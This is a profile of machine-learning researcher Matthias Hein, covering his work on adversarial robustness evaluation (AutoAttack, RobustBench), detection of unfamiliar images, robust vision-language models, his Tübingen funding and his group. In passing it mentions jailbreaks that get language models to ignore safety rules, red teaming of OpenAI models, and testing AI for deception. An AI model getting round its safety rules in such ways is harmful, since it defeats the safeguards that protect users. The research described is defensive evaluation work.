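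They tested 44 ImageNet models, with the detector set to accept 95 percent of familiar images. The share of unfamiliar images it also accepted, averaged over models and five test sets, fell from 42.5 to 34.9 percent, compared with 41.8 percent for the best earlier method. The group found that some of those five sets contain many ImageNet objects, so the result on NINCO is better evidence. The average share on NINCO fell by 10.9 percentage points, and the detector accepted 18.4 percent with the best model. Three of the 44 models did not improve, and two of these already had well-behaved feature vectors. The gain is large for such a simple change, but the detector still accepts about a third of unfamiliar images on average.

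### Testing the defences

Most defences against adversarial examples come without a proof of robustness. Their inventors test them with attacks and report the robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a classifier still gets right when an attacker may change each input within a fixed limit. If the attack is weak, the reported figure is too high.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two common causes of attack failure. One is the fixed step size used by the standard attack, projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that increases the network's loss. A poorly chosen step size makes the attack fail.

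The other cause is the usual loss function. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but it can make the network so confident that the computed gradient rounds to zero, which leaves the attack without a direction. Croce and Hein proposed the loss

−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the others 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if every score is 1,000 times as large. On one published CIFAR-10 model, an attack with the usual loss left a robust accuracy of 79.7 percent, while a version with the new loss reduced it to 41.2 percent.

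Their test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, one for each loss, which start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the network's scores, so it works even where gradients are useless. A classifier counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein fixed the settings once for all datasets and models, so users have nothing to tune and can't weaken the test by accident.

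They retested more than 50 models from 35 papers. Among 49 models without random components, robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one, which scored 0.03 points higher. It fell by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 defence dropped from 66.9 to 26.9 percent, and one MNIST defence from 64 percent to zero. The defences that held up best were forms of adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked examples.

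Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. For the most robust MNIST model, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 93.96 percent and a proof guaranteed 93.32 percent, so the true robust accuracy lies between those figures. On CIFAR-10 with larger changes to the images, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training.

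### A public ranking and its limits

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of models based on AutoAttack, which soon had more than 120 evaluations. The rules exclude classifiers that give no usable gradients, have some randomness in their outputs, or run an optimisation for every input, because these features often hinder attacks without making a model more robust. Anyone may submit a stronger attack, which matters because AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. One model had 18.5 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced this to 7.4 percent.

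Most of the collected models trained to resist small changes to every pixel were underconfident on familiar images, and they were often worse than ordinary models at detecting unfamiliar ones. They were also less accurate than ordinary models on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026), which describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness, finds that this accuracy gap has narrowed but is still substantial.

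Critics object that small pixel changes are a narrow model of real threats. In the main CIFAR-10 ranking, an attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 3 percent of its range. A real attacker can also rotate an image, change its colours or cover part of it. Croce and colleagues largely agree. They call resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a high rank does not guarantee safety in use. They also added a ranking for common image corruptions, which occur without an attacker.

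In their defence, they point out that models with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on corrupted images and on images from other sources. This supports them only partly, because those models were often more accurate on ordinary images too. A stronger argument is that robustness to small changes is necessary, since a classifier that changes its answer when no person would notice a difference is hard to trust with larger changes.

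### Models that combine images and text

Since 2023 the group has applied these ideas to vision-language models, which either answer in text when given images and text, or match images with text. CLIP is a widely used model that does the matching. Many other models use its image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, so an attack on the encoder can affect all of them.

Christian Schlarmann, Naman Deep Singh, Francesco Croce and Hein presented *Robust CLIP* at ICML in 2024. They trained CLIP's image encoder further on attacked images, without labels, so that its output stays close to the original encoder's output for the unaltered image. A 2025 paper uses robust CLIP models to measure how similar two images look to people. Other work from 2025 aims to make CLIP's text encoder robust too, because an attacker can alter text as easily as pixels.

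*DASH* (2025), by Maximilian Augustin, Yannic Neuhaus and Hein, deals with errors that occur without an attacker. Vision-language models can hallucinate, for example by reporting an object that is not in the picture. DASH searches for systematic hallucinations, in which a group of similar images triggers the same false report. Like the work on unfamiliar images, it concerns confident answers given without evidence.

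Hein also contributed to a 2025 paper on how to fairly compare attacks on language models. In February 2026 he and his colleagues published a study of manipulated images in long conversations with vision-language models.

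## What has he built in Tübingen, with whom and with whose money?

Hein returned in 2018 to Tübingen, where he had studied physics, and has done most of his robustness research since then. A company pays for his chair. The federal and state governments fund the centre he belongs to, and foundations in Germany and the United States have supported individual projects.

### A chair paid for by Bosch

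Bosch, the engineering group based near Stuttgart, pledged 5.5 million euros over ten years for the professorship. It put its total support for Cyber Valley at about seven million euros, so the chair probably accounts for most of it. Bosch and the university helped start Cyber Valley in 2016, and the university planned five new professorships as its first contribution.

The announcement described Hein's field as statistical learning for image processing and genetics, with an emphasis on reliable methods that people can understand. Its main example was lending, where an automated system may be more likely to approve a loan for a man than for a woman. Hein wanted to develop systems that rule out such discrimination, which he called "a goal well worth pursuing". The announcement did not mention adversarial examples, although he had been publishing on them since the previous year. His group's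 papers have since dealt much more with robustness than with fairness.

Bosch also sent Björn Andres, a physicist at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence (BCAI), to the university to set up a group under a scheme called Industry on Campus. Professors in this scheme work on industrial problems, such as predicting machine failures from vibrations too faint for people to notice. The announcement didn't link Hein's chair to any such application, but his group works with BCAI, mainly through joint papers and shared doctoral students.

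### The AI Center and the Cluster

Hein is a member of the Tübingen AI Center, a research institute that the University of Tübingen runs with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. It began in October 2018 as one of four new centres through which the federal research ministry wanted to concentrate German work on AI. The ministry provided about 6.6 million euros for the first four years, according to the university's *Tübingen to host one of four new Competence Centers for Machine Learning* (2018).

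The centre's aim of developing learning systems that cope with unexpected conditions suited Hein. Its coordinator, the neuroscientist Matthias Bethge, gave the example of a filter that should keep violent images off social media but misses them when someone makes them slightly blocky.

The centre's funding has since grown about twelvefold. Since July 2022 it has received 20 million euros a year, half from the federal government and half from Baden-Württemberg. When it held its founding event in July 2023, its directors were Bethge and Bernhard Schölkopf, in whose department Hein had written his doctoral thesis. There, the state's premier, Winfried Kretschmann, said the two governments would pay for the centre until at least 2028, according to Gesundheitsindustrie BW's *National Research Center for cutting-edge AI research in Tübingen celebrates inception* (2023). Bosch's ten years of funding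 also end around then.

Philipp Hennig, who works on probabilistic methods, has since become a director too. The Tübingen AI Center (2026) announced his appointment in July 2026, but his university page dates it to July 2025.

Hein does not help run the Tübingen AI Center. The centre's *Our team consists of 25 research groups with more than 300 scientists* lists him among the faculty but not on the eight-member steering committee. Several people he has worked with are on the committee, including Schölkopf, Hennig, Ulrike von Luxburg and Jonas Geiping.

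He is also a member of the Cluster of Excellence "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science", which brings machine learning into other sciences. He is a Fellow of the European research network ELLIS. Outside Tübingen, he regularly oversees the review of submitted papers as an area chair for ICML, NeurIPS and AISTATS, three of the field's main conferences. From 2013 to 2018 he was an action editor of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

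### The master's programme

Hein's largest organisational job at the university is coordinating the international master's programme in machine learning. Tübingen announced it in March 2019 as the first university programme of its kind in Germany, and in 2023 Kretschmann still called it the only one.

Teaching is in English, and there are few compulsory subjects. After a broad introduction to the fundamentals, students choose their own direction. In Saarbrücken, Hein had wanted to open machine learning courses to students of other subjects. The Tübingen programme also lets machine learning students take courses in ethics, philosophy, law or business administration.

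In *Young talent for artificial intelligence*, a December 2021 Cyber Valley interview, Hein described training good people as the most important way for science to reach society. At the time, some graduates were looking for doctoral positions and others were going into business. He also said he enjoyed having students challenge him because it forced him to question and justify his views.

Members of Hein's own group have also come from the master's programme in Tübingen. Christian Schlarmann and Naman Deep Singh, who worked on making the image-and-text model CLIP robust, both completed it before starting doctorates with him.

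### Project grants

Since his move, Hein has also received funding for his work from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker; the Carl Zeiss Foundation, a German science foundation; and Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy founded in 2024.

| Funder | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Three years | $300,000 | Adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety |
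| Carl Zeiss Foundation | February 2022 to January 2028 | €5 million | Safe machine learning in healthcare, and its certification |
| Schmidt Sciences | Probably from 2025 | Share of a $10 million round | How and why AI systems become less safe over long periods of operation |

The healthcare project, for which Hein is spokesperson, is by far the largest, but its money supports a team from many institutes. The partners include the radiology and ophthalmology departments of the university hospital, according to the University of Tübingen's *Safe AI systems and their certification in the healthcare sector* (2021). TÜV SÜD, a German testing and inspection company, and TÜV AI.Lab help develop the certification protocols. Data and practical cases come from three start-ups, AIRAmed and eye2you in Tübingen and Vara in Berlin, which develops AI to detect breast cancer. Cyber Valley's *AI & medicine*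 also lists researchers from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and from the Cluster's working group on ethics and philosophy.

The team wants medical AI to be robust, fair and reliable, to protect patients' data, and to explain its decisions to doctors and patients. These aims can conflict. For example, models trained to resist attacks are often less accurate on unaltered images. The researchers therefore study the aims together, on prototypes for particular medical uses.

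The University of Tübingen's *Certification and Foundations of Safe Machine Learning Systems in Healthcare* distinguishes statistical from provable certification. A statistical certificate is based on a sample. For instance, if a system makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen scans, its error rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. That figure holds only for scans like those in the sample, so a hospital with a different scanner may see more errors. A provable certificate, such as the guaranteed distances in Hein's 2017 paper, covers every change up to a given size, but only for one input at a time, and it does not show that the original answer was right.

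The team also plans automatic tools that companies and notified bodies (the organisations that check medical devices against European rules) could use themselves. It is studying how to certify updates too. Retraining changes a network's weights, so test results for the old version may not hold for the new one.

Open Philanthropy's grant is much smaller, at 100,000 dollars a year, and comes from its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also gave 590,000 dollars to Wieland Brendel, another Tübingen robustness researcher. It is now called Coefficient Giving, according to the University of Stuttgart's *IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety* (2026).

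Hein shares the Schmidt Sciences award with Geiping. It almost certainly belongs to the programme's first round, which dates from February 2025 and had 27 projects, according to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). An earlier version of Schmidt Sciences' page on Hein's award uses the programme's original name, AI Safety Science, which has since become Science of Trustworthy AI. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists 27 projects on understanding safety, the same number as in the first round, and one of them, "Long-Term Safety Behavior of Agents", fits the description of Hein and Geiping's work. The average in that round was about 370,000 dollars per project, though individual awards may have differed widely.

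The subject differs from Hein's earlier work, most of which concerns a single input and a single answer. An AI agent, which carries out tasks over many steps, could pass every short test and still go wrong later. Schmidt Sciences lists long interactions among the conditions in which today's safety tests often fail. Hein and Schlarmann's 2026 study of manipulated images in long conversations covers a related weakness.

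### The group and its collaborators

In 2026 Hein's doctoral students included Schlarmann and Maximilian Müller, his coauthor on detecting unfamiliar images. Müller, like Hein, came from physics, and he has a second supervisor, Gergely Neu, through ELLIS. Both students have also done red teaming for OpenAI, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Schlarmann did this as a paid freelancer from September 2023 to March 2025. For PaperBench, a test of whether AI can reproduce research papers, he also defined what would count as a successful reproduction of his paper on CLIP.

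Singh, Yannic Neuhaus, Valentyn Boreiko, Václav Voráček and Amit Peleg all published with Hein in 2025. In August 2026 the group's page at the University of Tübingen listed none of them as former researchers, so they were probably still members.

Hein co-supervises two more doctoral students. One of them, Niclas Popp, works at BCAI, where Jan Hendrik Metzen and Lukas Schott also supervise him. In 2025 the four of them and Dan Zhang published a paper on choosing training data for models that label every part of an image. Metzen had already written with Hein on attacks that use random search (2021) and on defences against adversarial patches (2023). Judging by these papers, Bosch's researchers share the group's interest in robustness.

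The other student, Nikolas Morshuis, works on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and also has Christian Baumgartner as a supervisor. Baumgartner led a research group in the Cluster and is now an assistant professor at the University of Lucerne, though part of his group remains in Tübingen. An MRI scan is faster if the scanner takes fewer measurements and a neural network fills in the rest, but the network may remove or invent a detail that matters for the diagnosis. In 2022 Morshuis, Baumgartner, Hein and Sergios Gatidis studied how such networks respond to realistic disturbances. A 2025 paper co-written by Schlarmann presents a method that produces several reconstructions from the same scan, so that doctors can see details that a single image might not show.

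Another of Hein's medical collaborators is Philipp Berens, a professor at Tübingen's Hertie Institute for AI in Brain Health. Hein's group has also worked on eye disease, using visual counterfactual explanations. These are images altered to show what would have to look different for a classifier to change its answer. A doctor can use them to judge whether the classifier relied on a sign of disease or on something irrelevant.

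Hein returned to the overconfidence of ReLU networks with Hennig and Hennig's doctoral student Agustinus Kristiadi. A Bayesian network averages the predictions from a range of plausible values for each weight, where an ordinary network uses one fixed value. Those predictions increasingly disagree far from the training data, so the averaged confidence no longer climbs towards 100 percent. The three published this result in 2020 and a stronger version in 2021.

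Geiping joined the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a separate research institute, in October 2023 and leads a group on safety and efficiency in machine learning. Before the Schmidt project appeared in publications, he had worked with Hein, Boreiko and Voráček on comparing jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules.

### Where former members went

The August 2026 group page lists 19 former researchers from Saarbrücken and Tübingen. Nine work for companies and seven at universities. Of the other three, Moritz Gerlach went to the federal research ministry, Alexander Meinke to an AI safety organisation, and Julian Bitterwolf to a venture that is not yet public.

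Meinke, who wrote "Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know" with Hein, left in 2023 for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He is the only one of the 19 whose listed employer specialises in AI safety.

David Stutz, whom Hein supervised with Bernt Schiele, left in 2022 and is now at DeepMind. In part of his research, he and his colleagues trained networks to tolerate the flipped bits that result from running a chip's memory at a lower voltage to save energy. Maximilian Augustin, who worked on hallucinated objects, moved to the French AI company Mistral AI in 2025. Among the Saarbrücken generation, Pedro Mercado and Syama Sundar Rangapuram work for Amazon Web Services in Berlin, and Quynh Nguyen heads research on AI and optimisation at the Vietnamese carmaker VinFast.

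Francesco Croce left the group in 2023 but has continued to publish with it. He is now an assistant professor at Aalto University and a principal investigator at the ELLIS Institute Finland. His thesis won the University of Tübingen's prize for the best doctorate in computer science and DAGM's 2024 dissertation award.

Maksym Andriushchenko has come back to Tübingen. He was Hein's master's student in Saarbrücken when they wrote their first paper on robustness guarantees, then took his doctorate at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. In September 2025 he joined the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and set up a group on AI safety and alignment. According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), the group studies AI agents built on language models and ways to evaluate their risks. He and Hein are now both on the AI Center's faculty, and Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* lists them under the same programme.

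### Public statements

Hein's public comments mostly concern fairness and reliability, and the best-documented ones come from the December 2021 interview with Cyber Valley. Supposedly neutral systems can make unfair decisions, for example when their training data is unbalanced. Hein said that defining fairness could not be the job of AI developers and called it "a societal question".

This is compatible with the 2018 announcement, in which he wanted to build systems that rule out discrimination. For example, suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women applying for a loan would repay it. A perfectly accurate bank approves exactly those people, so men get loans more often. If the bank instead approves 50 from each group, the rates are equal, but it turns away ten men who would have repaid and lends to ten women who will not. A developer can build a system to meet either standard, but Hein wanted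 society to choose between them.

His other frequently repeated remark is that he wants rules to ensure that AI systems work in practice as people expect. He was describing the goal of the healthcare project, and by rules he meant guidelines for certifying medical systems. In the same interview he argued that acceptance of AI in safety-critical fields depends on such reliability.

Hein also favours direct contact with the public, because people outside the field do not always understand how research works. He praised Cyber Valley's public engagement team and thought some other research centres were only beginning to debate the ethics of AI. In February 2022 he gave an interview for *Direktdurchwahl*, Cyber Valley's podcast.

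In November 2025 he commented on a fairer dataset for testing image AI. His comments were for Science Media Center Germany, which supplies journalists with experts' assessments of new research. The dataset was probably Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, which appeared in *Nature* that week. It contains more than 10,000 images, used with the consent of the people in them, and developers can use it to check their systems for bias.

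Hein did not discuss catastrophic risks from AI in the 2018 announcement or the 2021 interview, and his remarks on rules were limited to certification. The careers of Meinke and Andriushchenko and Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding him are not evidence of his views on either subject.
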